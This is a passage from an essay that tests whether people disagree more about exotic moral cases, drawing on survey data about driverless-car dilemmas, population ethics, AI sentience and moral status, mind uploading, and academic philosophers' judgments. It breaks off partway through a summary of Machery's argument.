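A breakdown by demographic group doesn't show how often individuals disagree. Awad and colleagues looked at the age, gender, education, income, politics and religion of 492,921 visitors who had filled in a survey. None of these characteristics divided people into groups with opposite preferences. Men and women both spared women more often, for example, although the preference was stronger among women. Suppose 54% of men and 58% of women would spare the woman in some dilemma. Both groups would lean the same way, but two people picked at random would have about a 50% chance of disagreeing.

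Like the people who answered the trolley questions, the visitors were not a representative sample. When Awad and colleagues reweighted the American answers to match the US population, the direction and order of the effects stayed the same, except for the weak preference between pedestrians and passengers.

### Three clusters of countries

To compare countries, Awad and colleagues took the 130 with at least 100 respondents, rescaled each effect by how much it varied between countries, and grouped countries with similar results. Three clusters emerged:

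- **Western:** North America and many European countries.
- **Eastern:** countries such as Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.
- **Southern:** Latin America, France and some countries with French influence.

The preferences for sparing the young and people of higher status were much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern one. People in the Southern cluster also had a weaker preference for humans over pets, and stronger preferences for women and for fit characters. Only the weak preference for pedestrians over passengers and the moderate preference for law-abiding pedestrians were about equally strong in all three clusters. So two of the three strongest preferences worldwide, for humans and for the young, varied more between clusters than these two did.

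Clusters can have similar averages even if the countries within them differ. People in economically unequal countries treated rich and poor characters more unequally. People in poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of jaywalkers. Awad and colleagues suggest this is because people there are used to seeing others break rules. If this explanation is right, people use their everyday experience of jaywalking, old age and wealth to judge the exotic case of a driverless car whose brakes have failed.

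Rescaling also makes it hard to see how large the differences between countries are. As with the trolley problems, most of the disagreement may well be between people in the same country.

### Adding a third answer

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argue that the Moral Machine website could hardly detect a preference for equality, because visitors always had to choose who would die. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how cars should be programmed, with a separate question for each attribute except species. About half had to choose which of two groups the car should kill. The rest could also answer that it should treat both groups' lives equally.

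When participants had to choose between saving men and saving women, 87.7% chose women. When they could also choose to treat both groups equally, 97.9% did so. For age, 96.1% chose to save children when forced to choose, but only 22.2% did when equal treatment was an option, and 77.3% chose equal treatment. Equal treatment was less popular when the groups differed in size. In that case 39.7% chose it, while the share who would save the larger group fell from 99.6% to 60%.

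In a second study, with 843 Americans, the third option was for the car to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering the attribute. Most people still chose it for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%). Law-breaking was the exception, with 53.1% preferring to spare law-abiding people over law-breakers. One possible reason is that jaywalkers may be partly responsible for the crash, whereas people are not responsible for their age.

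In a third study, 993 Americans chose which of two cars to allow on the road. One based its decisions only on features of the situation, such as how many people were in danger and whether it would have to swerve. The other also used features of the people, such as their age, gender and status. Of the participants, 89.9% chose the first car.

Bigman and Gray also imagine a version of the website that forces people to choose between black and white victims. The totals might reveal a racial bias, but they wouldn't show that people want cars to discriminate by race.

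Forced choices also produced much more lopsided results in their study than on the website, where people spared women only 56% of the time and the young 74.5%. This is probably because their questions mentioned only one difference between the groups. Someone who thinks gender hardly matters may still pick the women because they have nothing else to go by. On the website, the same person could go by the number of victims or by who was jaywalking.

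### The reply about wording and sliders

In a published reply, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) object to the wording of Bigman and Gray's first study. Two of its options mentioned killing, while the third mentioned only treating lives equally. They say the third option could just as accurately have been described as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately, which sounds much less attractive. When Bigman and Gray used more neutral wording in their second study, the share choosing equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. The two studies also had different samples, so the wording may not explain the whole drop.

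The reply argues that visitors to the website could also express a belief in equality by ignoring an attribute. Someone who thought age was irrelevant could let the car drive straight on every time. If millions had done this, the effect of age would have been close to zero.

The reply also includes unpublished data from the website. After a session, users could set nine sliders to show how much each attribute should matter, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. More than 99% of those who saw the sliders moved at least one, which gave Awad and colleagues data from 585,531 people. These users still clearly favored humans, larger groups, the young and people crossing legally. The most common answer was the midpoint for gender, fitness, pedestrians versus passengers, and swerving versus staying on course.

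People's slider answers clearly contradicted their earlier choices only on social status. They had tended to spare higher-status characters, but on the slider they mostly chose to treat characters equally. Awad and colleagues suggest that the earlier choices reveal an implicit bias that users wouldn't want a car to act on.

The sliders may understate support for equality, though. Each started at a position estimated from the user's earlier choices, and Paulo and colleagues suggest that people may have been reluctant to contradict themselves. Even so, the two sides' data are largely consistent on gender, fitness and status, and conflict mainly on age.

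### Disagreement about the same crash

The disagreement rates show how much depends on the question. These are calculated from Bigman and Gray's results, counting all three answers separately where there were three:

| The groups differ in | Two options | Third option: treat both equally | Third option: decide without considering the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 22% | 4% | 14% |
| Age | 7% | 35% | 48% |
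| Number | 1% | 48% | 30% |

The first column alone suggests that gender divides people far more than age does. The other two suggest the opposite, even though the crash is the same, and equally unfamiliar, in all three.

Nearly everyone thinks that gender shouldn't matter, but the forced choice creates disagreement because people who have to choose anyway don't all pick the same side. Some people want cars to favor children and others want them to ignore age, but almost all of the second group will save the child if they have to choose, so the forced choice hides their disagreement. Allowing a third answer, that the trait shouldn't matter, also raises the highest possible disagreement rate from 50% to 67%. That can't explain the results for gender, where people disagreed less when they had the third answer.

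A single exotic case can therefore produce near-unanimity or an almost even split, depending on which answers people may give. This is a problem for testing the hypothesis by comparing studies that allow different answers. For example, users of the Reddit forum can blame everyone or no one, while users of the Moral Machine had to choose which group would die. If the forum's dilemmas turned out to be more or less divisive than the website's, the extra answers might be the reason.

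### What equal treatment would require

Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that people who choose "treat both equally" mainly want impartiality, which means that the victims' personal characteristics have no influence on the decision. Impartiality rules out those characteristics as reasons, but the car still needs a rule for where to steer. It could stay on course, choose at random, or alternate between the two kinds of victim from one crash to the next.

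These rules can have very different results. Suppose a car is heading toward a mother and her child and can swerve to avoid either one, but not both. If it stays on course, it kills both. If it picks at random among its three options, it kills both a third of the time. A car could avoid this by first ruling out unnecessary deaths and then choosing at random which of the two to save.

Paulo and colleagues tested the three rules on 102 people. In one version, a car had to hit either a doctor or a homeless person, and the third option was to alternate between killing doctors and homeless people. All three options mention killing, which addresses the complaint about wording. Averaged over the dilemmas, 76% of participants chose the impartial option when it meant staying on course, 67% when it meant choosing at random, and 61% when it meant alternating.

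The dilemma made an even bigger difference. Participants chose an impartial rule 90% of the time for gender and 74% for status, but only 41% for age, where most would save the child. In Bigman and Gray's studies, 77% and 61% had wanted cars to ignore age. The sample was small, but the reversal suggests that some people favor treating young and old equally until they learn what the car would do.

A vague answer can also make people seem to agree more than they do, as merging the forum's labels did. Suppose 98 out of 100 people choose equal treatment, but half of them want the car to stay on course and half want it to toss a coin. The disagreement rate is 4% if we compare people's answers and 52% if we compare the rules they have in mind.

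Random choice may be more popular than critics expected. *Equal Chances or Fewer Victims?* (Matros, Bilen and Matros, 2026) reports three experiments on crashes that set one life against many. People robustly supported giving passengers and pedestrians equal chances of survival, even when they could choose other odds. Paulo and colleagues had suggested in 2024 that people might reject random choice once they understood it, because it would often kill the larger group. The new results are hard to reconcile with the 81.6% who wanted to save the larger group in Bigman and Gray's second study, unless people's views about saving the larger group also depend on the options they are given.

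### The German rules of 2017

In 2017 the German Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving proposed what Awad and colleagues describe as the first official guidelines for the ethical choices of driverless cars. Two of its rules cover some of the attributes on the website:

- **Rule 7** gives human life top priority over animal life in a dilemma. This agrees with the strongest preference on the website.
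- **Rule 9** prohibits any distinction based on personal features, such as age. It takes no clear position on whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save many.

Awad and colleagues say the ban on considering age clearly clashes with the public's preference for sparing the young. They don't think governments have to follow that preference, but they warn of a strong backlash when a driverless car first sacrifices children in a dilemma.

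Whether people's answers clash with the rule depends on how the question is asked. In the forced choice, 96% of Bigman and Gray's participants would break the rule by saving children over the elderly. When they were given a third option, most of them supported the rule, but most participants in the 2025 study did not. The ban on considering gender has much firmer support, since large majorities wanted cars to ignore gender under every wording that allowed that answer.

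The German guidelines also prohibit people who create traffic risks from sacrificing uninvolved people. Awad and colleagues doubt that this rule would be equally welcome everywhere, because attitudes to jaywalkers differ so much between countries.

### Criticism of moral polling

The philosopher John Harris rejected the whole project in 2020. According to Paulo and colleagues, he compared it to deciding whether the world is flat by asking people which answer they would prefer. He thought public morality develops slowly through history, literature and personal experience, whereas the website collected uninformed preferences "given instantly and thoughtlessly". He also thought the researchers had ignored the law. He cited an English case from 1884 in which two shipwrecked sailors faced a murder charge for killing and eating their cabin boy, although they did it to save three lives.

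Paulo and colleagues reply that laws can change, and that in a democracy the public's preferences may reasonably influence how they change. They also point out that the sailors were acting in an emergency, whereas governments can regulate driverless cars before any crash happens. Jean-François Bonnefon, one of the researchers behind the website, has said that the team never intended to use a poll to settle what cars should do.

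Harris's complaint about instant answers matters for the hypothesis even if polling is legitimate. Awad and colleagues accept that different methods may draw out different parts of "fragmented, inconsistent preferences that have yet to be solidified". If so, some of the apparent disagreement between people is individuals wavering. They also expect that views may change after driverless cars start to face dilemmas and kill identifiable people. That would be a useful test of the hypothesis, because the same case would have become less exotic.

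Researchers have built on the forced choices, including by training a voting system on them. *Moral Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) uses the preference for humans over animals as a rule for testing driving software. This is one of the safer uses because, although Bigman and Gray didn't ask about animals, most people who used the sliders didn't choose equality when they could have.

*Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) applies the website's national preferences to robots that must decide whom to help first. It replaces death with less serious harms, without claiming that the two kinds of case are morally equivalent. But it keeps the forced choice, even though a robot could instead help whoever asked first, which people might overwhelmingly prefer to any ranking by age or status.

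### Judging ordinary traffic

Every scenario on the website assumed that the car could identify everyone involved and predict exactly who would die. Awad and colleagues admit that this is technologically unrealistic. Real cars mostly distribute small risks among road users, for example by driving closer to one than to another.

Krügel and Uhl (2024) argue in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* that researchers should study these everyday decisions as well as crashes. In studies of this kind, a driverless car travels between two other road users, and participants choose its position in the lane. Staying in the middle minimizes the total risk of an accident. A commentary on this research, Horasis' *The ethics of autonomous driving*, reports that people choose the middle when the vehicles on both sides have equal numbers of passengers, and otherwise move the car closer to the vehicle with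 fewer.

This can reduce the expected number of deaths even though it makes an accident more likely. Suppose the vehicle on the left carries four people, the vehicle on the right carries one, and a collision would kill everyone in the vehicle that is hit. If the car stays in the middle of the lane, its chance of hitting each vehicle is one in a million per trip, so over a million trips we would expect two accidents and five deaths. If moving right lowers the chance of hitting the left vehicle to 0.5 in a million and raises the chance of hitting the right one to 1.7 in a million, we would expect 2.2 accidents but 3.7 deaths.

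Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*, studied such preferences among nearly 11,000 people in eight countries and found them strikingly similar, unlike views about crashes. This fits the hypothesis, since sharing a road is more familiar than choosing whom to kill. But the tasks also differ because people choosing a position in a lane can compromise, so two people who would give opposite answers in a forced choice might place the car a few centimeters apart. Similar averages across countries also don't show that individuals agree. A fairer comparison would let people set the odds in a crash, as Matros and colleagues did, or allow only two positions in the lane.

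*Morality on the road* (2025) covers driving situations that are even more ordinary. In one story, a parent is rushing to get a child to school and reaches a yellow light. Across versions, the parent is either caring or abusive, stops or speeds up, and either gets the child there on time or has a minor accident. Participants, who all had at least a master's degree in philosophy, rated the acceptability of the parent's conduct from 1 to 10. The average rating was 7.8 for the caring parent who stopped and 2.9 for the abusive parent who sped up.

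The 274 participants had also answered questions about which ethical theory they leaned toward. The study found no significant difference in how people who emphasize character, rules or consequences weighed the parts of the story, though Ana and Ben would weigh them differently. Responses varied more within each school of thought than between schools.

This is only modest evidence that people agree on everyday cases. Only 37 participants leaned toward rule-based ethics, so the study could easily have missed a difference. A second story, about driving a cat to an animal hospital, produced such weak results that the researchers dropped it from later analyses. Even for the school run, the details of the story and the participants' ethical leanings explained only about half of the variation in ratings. The other half includes any disagreement between people who read the same version and leaned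 toward the same theory.

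## Cases outside all experience: population size, artificial minds and mind uploading

Driverless cars and runaway trains exist, but nobody has ever chosen the size of a civilization, met an artificial mind that definitely had feelings, or known someone who moved into a computer. People agree closely on some questions in these three areas and split almost evenly on others, which suggests that strangeness alone isn't enough to divide them.

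### Small and very happy, or large and less happy

Population ethics compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. Totalism ranks populations by their total happiness, counting suffering as negative, and averagism ranks them by their average happiness. When two populations are the same size, both rules rank them the same way, because the total is the average multiplied by the number of people. Most everyday choices affect people who will exist anyway, so a totalist and an averagist could go for years without noticing that they follow different rules, like Mr. Red and Ms. Green.

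Totalism and averagism can conflict when populations differ in size. Suppose happiness runs from −100, the worst suffering imaginable, to +100, the greatest bliss, with 0 as neutral. A thousand people at +100 have a total of 100,000. A million people at +1, whose lives are barely worth living, have a total of a million, so totalism ranks the larger population higher. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion in 1984. Averagism avoids it, but can count creating more people in agony as an improvement. If a thousand people live at −100, adding another thousand at −90 raises the average to −95. Most philosophers reject averagism because of cases like this.

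Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, tested the views of ordinary Americans in nine online experiments with 5,776 participants. In most of the choices between civilizations, participants had to assume that neither one would suffer from overpopulation or run out of resources. They answered on a scale from 1 to 7, and in this table a rating above 4 favors the larger population:

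| Choice | Higher average | Higher total | Mean rating | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A million people at 0, or the same million plus one at +100 | Larger | Larger | 5.06 | 0.99 |
| 4,000 people at +60, or 6,000 at +40 | Smaller | Equal | 2.35 | 1.55 |
| 1,000 happy people, or 10,000 equally happy people | Equal | Larger | 5.12 | 1.84 |
| 1,000 people at +100, or 100,000 at +70 | Smaller | Larger | 4.21 | 2.17 |
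| 1,000 people at +100, or a billion at +50 | Smaller | Larger | 3.55 | 2.15 |

Participants in the last two rows were told to think carefully. For comparison, answers spread evenly over all seven points would have a standard deviation of 2. The first choice is as far from anyone's experience as the others, yet people's ratings of it were close together. Ratings differed most when the average favored one population and the total favored the other, as the model of Ana and Ben predicts.

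The pattern is imperfect evidence for the model. One extra person in a million is a small change, which may have kept ratings of the first choice near the middle. People also disagreed almost as much about 1,000 or 10,000 equally happy people, where the average and the total don't conflict. Some participants seem to have had other reasons to care about size. On average, participants preferred 10,000 happy people to 1,000 but preferred one billion to ten billion, and several mentioned crowding even though they were supposed to rule it out.

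### What an average of "equally good" conceals

Caviola and colleagues conclude that participants were, on average, roughly indifferent between 1,000 people at +100 and 100,000 people at +70. But few individuals may have been indifferent. The careful thinkers' responses had a mean of 4.21 and a standard deviation of 2.17, so at most 47% of them could have chosen the midpoint, even if everyone else chose 1 or 7. The other 53% or more preferred one civilization to the other, and their preferences nearly canceled out in the average.

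None of the experiments went as far as Parfit's example. The closest was a choice between 1,000 people at +100 and a billion at +50, where the larger population has 500,000 times as much total happiness. Participants still leaned slightly toward the smaller one. Caviola and colleagues suspect that many people set a minimum acceptable average, and that no increase in numbers can make up for falling below it. They predict that people would probably also reject an enormous population at +1.

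Another experiment compared 1,000 people at +100 or −100 with a population of the same 1,000 people plus 1,000 more at a less extreme level. When the extra people were at +10 or −10, 40% of participants gave the strongest averagist answer and 7% gave the strongest totalist answer. At +90 or −90, the shares were 17% and 16%, and the other two-thirds gave an answer in between. Most people therefore don't apply either rule strictly. In the version with suffering, participants on average preferred to add 1,000 people at −90 to a world of people at −100. Averagism implies this preference, and most philosophers reject averagism for that reason.

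### Misreadings and unsettled views

Some of this disagreement may reflect confusion about the questions rather than different moral views. When one experiment let people answer that the question made no sense to them or that they didn't know, fewer than 2% did so. But that experiment asked only about adding one person to a world, and the harder choices caused a good deal of confusion.

In the experiment with the billion people at +50, 159 of 622 participants gave the wrong answer when asked how someone at 0 would feel. Of these, 96 thought that person would be extremely unhappy. On that reading, +50 could be the neutral point, and a totalist would choose a thousand blissful lives over a billion that are neither good nor bad. Caviola and colleagues excluded these participants, but found the same pattern when they included them.

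Only 47% of participants recognized that 4,000 people with happiness of +60 have the same total happiness as 6,000 people at +40. Those who answered every question about averages and totals correctly still preferred the higher average, so arithmetic mistakes don't fully explain the preference.

Different interpretations also affected answers to a simpler question: what percentage of a world's people must be happy for it to be better that the world exists? When Caviola and colleagues described the happiness and suffering only as mild, 19.6% of participants answered 50% or 51%, which gives the two equal weight. When they added that the two were exactly equally intense, 37% did. Without that detail, some people had probably imagined the suffering as more intense. The standard deviation also fell from 14.6 to 12.7 points, though a difference that small could be chance. The remaining spread suggests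 that people also differ in how much weight they give suffering. The most common answer was 51%, but the average was about 62%.

Many people probably have no settled view about adding new lives. After the experiment with the extra 1,000 people, participants answered a general question about whether it is good or bad to create people who are less happy, or less unhappy, than the current average. Of those who had judged happy populations, 27% gave averagist answers to the specific questions and then a totalist answer to the general one. Of those who had judged unhappy populations, 35% did. These people would be classified as totalists or averagists depending on which question was used.

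### Thinking longer about population size

In two of the experiments, some participants were told to follow their first gut reaction and others to think long and hard. In the five choices that compared a population with 1,000 people at +100 or −100, reflection moved the average answer toward totalism for both happy and unhappy populations, but it didn't reduce disagreement. The standard deviation was larger among those told to reflect in eight of the ten comparisons. For 100,000 people at +50, for example, it was 2.08 in that group and 1.76 in the gut-reaction group.

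This is weak evidence that reflection polarizes people. The same participants answered all five questions, so the comparisons aren't independent. In most cases the average also moved toward the middle of the scale, where answers have more room to spread out on both sides. In the experiment with the extra 1,000 people, answers after reflection were more spread out in all three choices about suffering, but slightly less spread out in two of the three about happiness. Discussing a question with people who disagree might also have a stronger effect, in either direction, than thinking alone for a minute.

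### More familiar versions of the same questions

The population experiments included no ordinary moral item, such as a broken promise. The closest was a version of the question about happy and unhappy people in which everyone in the world has the same mixture of happy and unhappy times. People know what a mixed life is like, even if they have never had to decide whether a world should exist. This more familiar version produced no more agreement than the original. When happiness and suffering were equally intense, participants wanted lives to be happy 60% of the time, with a standard deviation of 13.5 points. In the original version, they wanted 62% of people to be happy, with a standard deviation of 12.7 points.

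In 2019, the economist Dean Spears asked about a more ordinary decision. According to Caviola and colleagues, his participants read about a couple considering another child and rated whether it mattered morally that the child's life would be full of happiness or full of suffering. Nearly 75% thought that both mattered, and 15% thought that only the suffering did. Two participants chosen at random would therefore disagree about 40% of the time, even though whether to have a child is a common decision.

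Participants' answers to a question about their own lives only weakly predicted their answers about populations. Caviola and colleagues asked whether people would relive the worst day of their lives to relive the best. Those who were less willing tended to want a higher proportion of happiness in a world, but the correlation was −0.11, which accounts for about 1% of the variation. This fits the hypothesis that familiar judgments are poor predictors of exotic ones, although trading off one's own good and bad days isn't really a moral judgment.

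### Whether AI systems have experiences

Disputes about artificial minds are factual as well as moral. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) surveyed 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024 for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*. They defined subjective experience as the ability to perceive and feel things from one's own point of view. The median adult estimated a 5% chance that an AI system with this ability already existed, and the median researcher estimated 1%.

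People's forecasts for 2100 varied widely. The median adult gave a 60% chance that such a system would exist by then, but a quarter of adults gave 24% or less and a quarter gave 95% or more. The median researcher gave 70%, with a quarter at 30% or less and a quarter at 95% or more, so knowing more about AI did little to reduce disagreement. However, only about 6% of invited researchers took part, and expertise in building AI isn't expertise in consciousness. Both groups' average confidence in their own forecasts was about 52 out of 100, so many of the forecasts were probably guesses.

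The public was also more likely than researchers to think an AI system would need subjective experience to work as well as a skilled human therapist (68% compared with 43%). A successful AI therapist would therefore persuade some people, but not others, that it had subjective experience.

The AIMS survey, which the research group Sentience Institute runs in the United States, lets people answer "not sure". In *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026) report that 17% of a nationally representative sample in late 2024 thought sentient AI already existed, 45% thought it didn't and 38% weren't sure. If "not sure" counts as a separate answer, two people chosen at random from this sample would give different answers 62% of the time. Among those who said yes or no, the rate is 40%. Much of the apparent disagreement is therefore between people who have a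 view and people who aren't sure.

Pauketat and colleagues put the same questions to a second sample, from the recruitment platform Prolific. More of these people had talked with an AI (64%, compared with 29% of the first sample), and fewer were unsure whether sentient AI existed (25%). Their disagreement rate on that question was 52%. On whether sentient AI is possible, however, the rate was about 65% in both samples. Experience with AI might help people agree about current systems but not about what is possible. The Prolific sample was also more liberal, more educated and less religious, so experience may not explain the difference.

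### What people would owe an artificial mind

Dreksler and colleagues also asked whether society should protect the welfare of various groups for their own sake, and how an AI system should be treated if the respondent were confident that it had subjective experience. They included several familiar groups, so answers about familiar and unfamiliar groups can be compared within one survey. The disagreement rates below are based on four separate answers ("agree", "disagree", "neither" and "don't know"), so the highest possible rate is 75%.

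| Statement | Agree | Disagree | Don't know | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society should protect humans | 96% | 1% | 1% | 9% |
| Society should protect animals | 91% | 3% | under 1% | 16% |
| Society should protect corporations and other organizations | 49% | 29% | 1% | 63% |
| Society should protect AI with subjective experience | 43% | 32% | 5% | 67% |
| Such an AI should treat all other beings well | 85% | 6% | 3% | 27% |
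| Such an AI should be accountable for its actions | 77% | 10% | 3% | 39% |
| Such an AI should have legal protection from harm | 48% | 28% | 6% | 65% |
| Such an AI should have autonomy | 33% | 51% | 5% | 62% |

People disagreed about protecting corporations almost as much as about protecting artificial minds, even though everyone has dealt with corporations. Among the AI researchers, the rates were 64% for corporations and 66% for AI. The strangeness of artificial minds therefore may not explain the disagreement about them, although it might seem to if we compared them only with humans and animals. Some of the disagreement about corporations may arise because some people think of the staff and others of the legal entity.

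People probably disagree about animals more than the near-consensus suggests, too. Survey respondents can support protecting animals without giving anything up, and the statement leaves open what protection would involve. In the nationally representative AIMS sample, 90% of people ate meat. Respondents might have split much more over a ban on factory farms, which would require them to weigh animal welfare against cheap food.

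The last four statements are about the same imaginary being, so they are equally exotic. Yet people largely agreed that it should treat others well and disagreed about whether the law should protect it. People already share the first rule, and applying it to an AI requires no sacrifice from humans, but legal protection could restrict what people do with machines they own. The disagreement may therefore depend more on conflicting interests than on how exotic the being is.

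Few people said "don't know" to any of these statements, whereas 38% were unsure whether sentient AI exists. The surveys offered different answer options, but they also asked different questions. Someone can be clear about what a machine with feelings would deserve without knowing whether one exists. Some people who were unsure may also have chosen "neither agree nor disagree", the answer 20% gave about protecting AI with subjective experience.

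Opinions on that statement were spread almost evenly: 18% strongly disagreed, 14% somewhat disagreed, 27% somewhat agreed and 16% strongly agreed. At least a third of people therefore claimed a firm view. Some may have rejected the premise that AI could have subjective experience. A quarter of the public put the chance that it never will at 70% or more, and people who consider such an AI impossible would find it hard to say what they would owe it.

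People who accept the premise could still disagree about a particular machine. The survey asked how confident respondents would need to be that an AI had subjective experience before giving it at least some moral consideration. The median for the public was 67%, but a quarter said 40% or less and a quarter said 83% or more. Suppose two people agree that feelings matter and both think a chatbot is 60% likely to have them. The one who needs 40% confidence would take its interests into account, while the one who needs 83% would ignore them.

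Wording matters here as well. In the Sentience Institute's first AIMS survey, from 2021, 75% of people agreed that sentient AIs deserve respect, but only 48% agreed that they deserve to be included in the moral circle. These are disagreement rates of 38% and 50%. Respect may sound like ordinary politeness, whereas "moral circle" is a philosophers' phrase that people could take to mean full equality with humans. The AIMS agreement figures also leave out everyone who chose "no opinion", so they overstate how decided the public is.

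Average moral concern for AI rose between 2021 and 2023, according to *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026). A passionate minority could have raised the average on its own, so the rise doesn't show that opinions converged. Comparing the distribution of answers from year to year would show whether disagreement shrinks as more people talk to AI systems and the case becomes less exotic.

### Copying a mind to a computer

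Mind uploading is a speculative technology that would copy or transfer a person's brain into digital form. Some people hope it could let them live on after their bodies die. *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* examines who considers it moral or immoral. Predictors of approval include people's sense of existential meaning and their beliefs about an afterlife. The study treats uploading as a possible secular afterlife that may clash with common intuitions about souls.

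Beliefs about souls could divide people who have the same values. Suppose Maria and Tom both think that saving a life is good and killing is wrong, and a dying patient asks to have her mind uploaded to a computer in a procedure that will destroy her brain. Maria approves because she thinks a mind is a pattern of information, so she expects the patient to survive in the computer. Tom thinks a person has a soul that no scan can capture. He expects the patient to die and be replaced by a convincing imitation, so he condemns the procedure. They could still have agreed about theft, promises and kindness all their lives, because those judgments rarely depend on beliefs about souls.

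This differs from the disagreement between Ana and Ben, who accept the same description of each option but weigh its features differently. A survey could separate the two by first asking whether the patient would survive, then asking for a verdict on the assumption that she would. If Tom approved on that assumption, his original objection was about what uploading does to a person. If he still condemned it, he might think that people shouldn't try to escape death, or he might find the idea disgusting. Asking him about an ordinary life-saving treatment, such as a heart transplant, would show whether he objects to prolonging life in general.

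Approving of uploading is also separate from caring about the mind that results. Tom might want to ban uploading and still think it wrong to torture or delete an existing copy, just as a person who opposes human cloning can believe that a cloned child has the same rights as any other.

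## Philosophers' verdicts and the dispute over unusual thought experiments

Most people who answer surveys about trolleys or artificial minds are thinking about these cases for the first time, while philosophers have often thought about them for years. If people disagree about exotic cases mainly because the cases are new to them, philosophers should agree with one another more than other people do.

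### What philosophers answered in 2020

In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, an online poll of academic philosophers, 1,785 people (23% of those invited) answered between 50 and 100 questions each. Two of the questions were the switch and footbridge versions of the trolley problem, and two others were equally exotic. One was whether respondents would enter an experience machine, which would give them any experiences they liked while their bodies floated in a tank. The other was whether a traveler survives a teletransporter, which destroys the traveler and builds an exact copy elsewhere from new matter.

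The organizers also asked about some familiar moral controversies, so we can compare disagreement about the two kinds of case. The last two columns give the chance that two philosophers differ. The first of these includes only philosophers who took a side, and the second counts "other" as a third answer.

| Question | Main answers | Other | Disagreement rate, sides only | Disagreement rate with "other" |
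|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-trimester abortion | 82% permissible, 13% not | 5% | 24% | 31% |
| Capital punishment | 75% impermissible, 18% permissible | 7% | 31% | 40% |
| Eating animals | 48% permissible, 45% not | 10% | 50% | 56% |
| Trolley: divert it? | 63% yes, 13% no | 23% | 29% | 53% |
| Footbridge: push? | 56% no, 22% yes | 22% | 40% | 59% |
| Experience machine: enter? | 77% no, 13% yes | 10% | 25% | 38% |
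| Teletransporter | 40% death, 35% survival | 25% | 50% | 65% |

The fairest comparison is between the first three questions and the two trolley cases, because all five are moral questions that involve conflict. Among philosophers who took a side, the average disagreement rate is about 35% for both groups, so strangeness does not seem to increase disagreement. Counting "other" as an answer raises the averages to 42% for the ordinary questions and 56% for the trolley cases.

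The wording may explain much of that gap. The trolley questions were about what one *ought* to do, so philosophers who thought diverting the trolley was permissible but not required had no suitable answer except "other". The abortion question was only about what was permissible. Some philosophers may also have been undecided about the trolley because of the case itself, not the wording. Five questions the organizers picked from well-known disputes can't settle the matter.

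The survey can't show how far agreement falls between easy ordinary cases and hard exotic ones, because it contains nothing like the unpaid loan, which presumably nearly every philosopher would condemn. Respondents came closest to unanimity on a non-moral claim, that some adult humans are conscious, which 95% accepted and only two people rejected.

Philosophers who agree about some questions may still disagree about others. The organizers looked for the ten answers that best predicted a philosopher's other answers, and those ten explained only about 12% of the variation. That figure covers all of philosophy, including logic and perception, so moral views alone might be more predictable.

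More time with the trolley problem doesn't seem to produce agreement either. Among philosophers who had also taken a similar survey in 2009, the largest shift on any question was toward not diverting the trolley. The lead for diverting it shrank by about 12 percentage points, so these philosophers were more evenly divided eleven years later.

### How order and wording affect experts

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested whether philosophers judge exotic cases more steadily than other people do. They changed the order in which people read the cases, which shouldn't matter to what is right. The change affected philosophers' judgments about as much as other people's.

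For a follow-up, *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone rated two cases from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). One was the switch case, and the other involved either pushing a hiker in front of a boxcar or dropping a person onto the track through a trapdoor.

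People who read the switch case first rated it 3.2 on average. People who had just judged a push or a drop rated it 4.2, apparently because they carried over some of their disapproval. Ratings of the push case changed much less, from 5.5 when it came first to 5.2 when it came second.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman looked for expertise that would protect people from this order effect and found none. Among professors specializing in ethics, 26% rated the two cases as equally bad when the switch case came first, but 56% did so when it came second. Philosophers who claimed expertise on trolley problems shifted as much as the rest. Half of all participants were told to consider arguments on both sides and had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long as the other half, but order affected them just as much.

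Order accounts for only a small part of the disagreement, though. We calculate from the size of the shift that order explains less than a tenth of the variation in ratings of the switch case.

Wording had a larger effect. In another problem, a disease was expected to kill 800 people. One program would save 200 for certain, while the other had a one in four chance of saving all 800 and a three in four chance of saving nobody. Only 32% of philosophers chose the gamble when the outcomes were described as lives saved, compared with 79% when the same outcomes were described as deaths.

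These answers also allow a direct comparison of how much philosophers and other academics disagree:

| | Philosophers | Other academics |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the gamble, "saved" wording | 32% | 43% |
| Chose the gamble, "die" wording | 79% | 83% |
| Disagreement rate, "saved" wording | 44% | 49% |
| Disagreement rate, "die" wording | 33% | 28% |
| Average disagreement rate | 38% | 39% |

Philosophical training made almost no difference to disagreement on this problem. Two philosophers who read different wordings would disagree 60% of the time, more often than two who read the same wording.

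Some dispute that the effect of wording is a mistake. The psychologist David Mandel suggests that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the program with the certain outcome more attractive. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that this reading should then have the same effect in the second problem people saw, but answers to that problem were closer to an even split.

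The evidence on general principles is mixed. In the 2012 study, 62% of philosophers who read the switch case first endorsed the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harming someone as a means is worse than harming them as a side effect. Only 46% of those who read the cases in the other order endorsed it. The follow-up found no such difference. The effects on individual cases seem more secure, and according to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, later studies have confirmed them.

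### Machery's argument from unusual cases

In *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds* (2017), Machery argues that philosophers rely too heavily on verdicts about strange cases. The part of his argument that matters here can be put in four steps:

1. Thought experiments usually describe unusual cases.
2. They often pull apart features that normally go together.
3. People judge less reliably when a case is unusual or separates such features.
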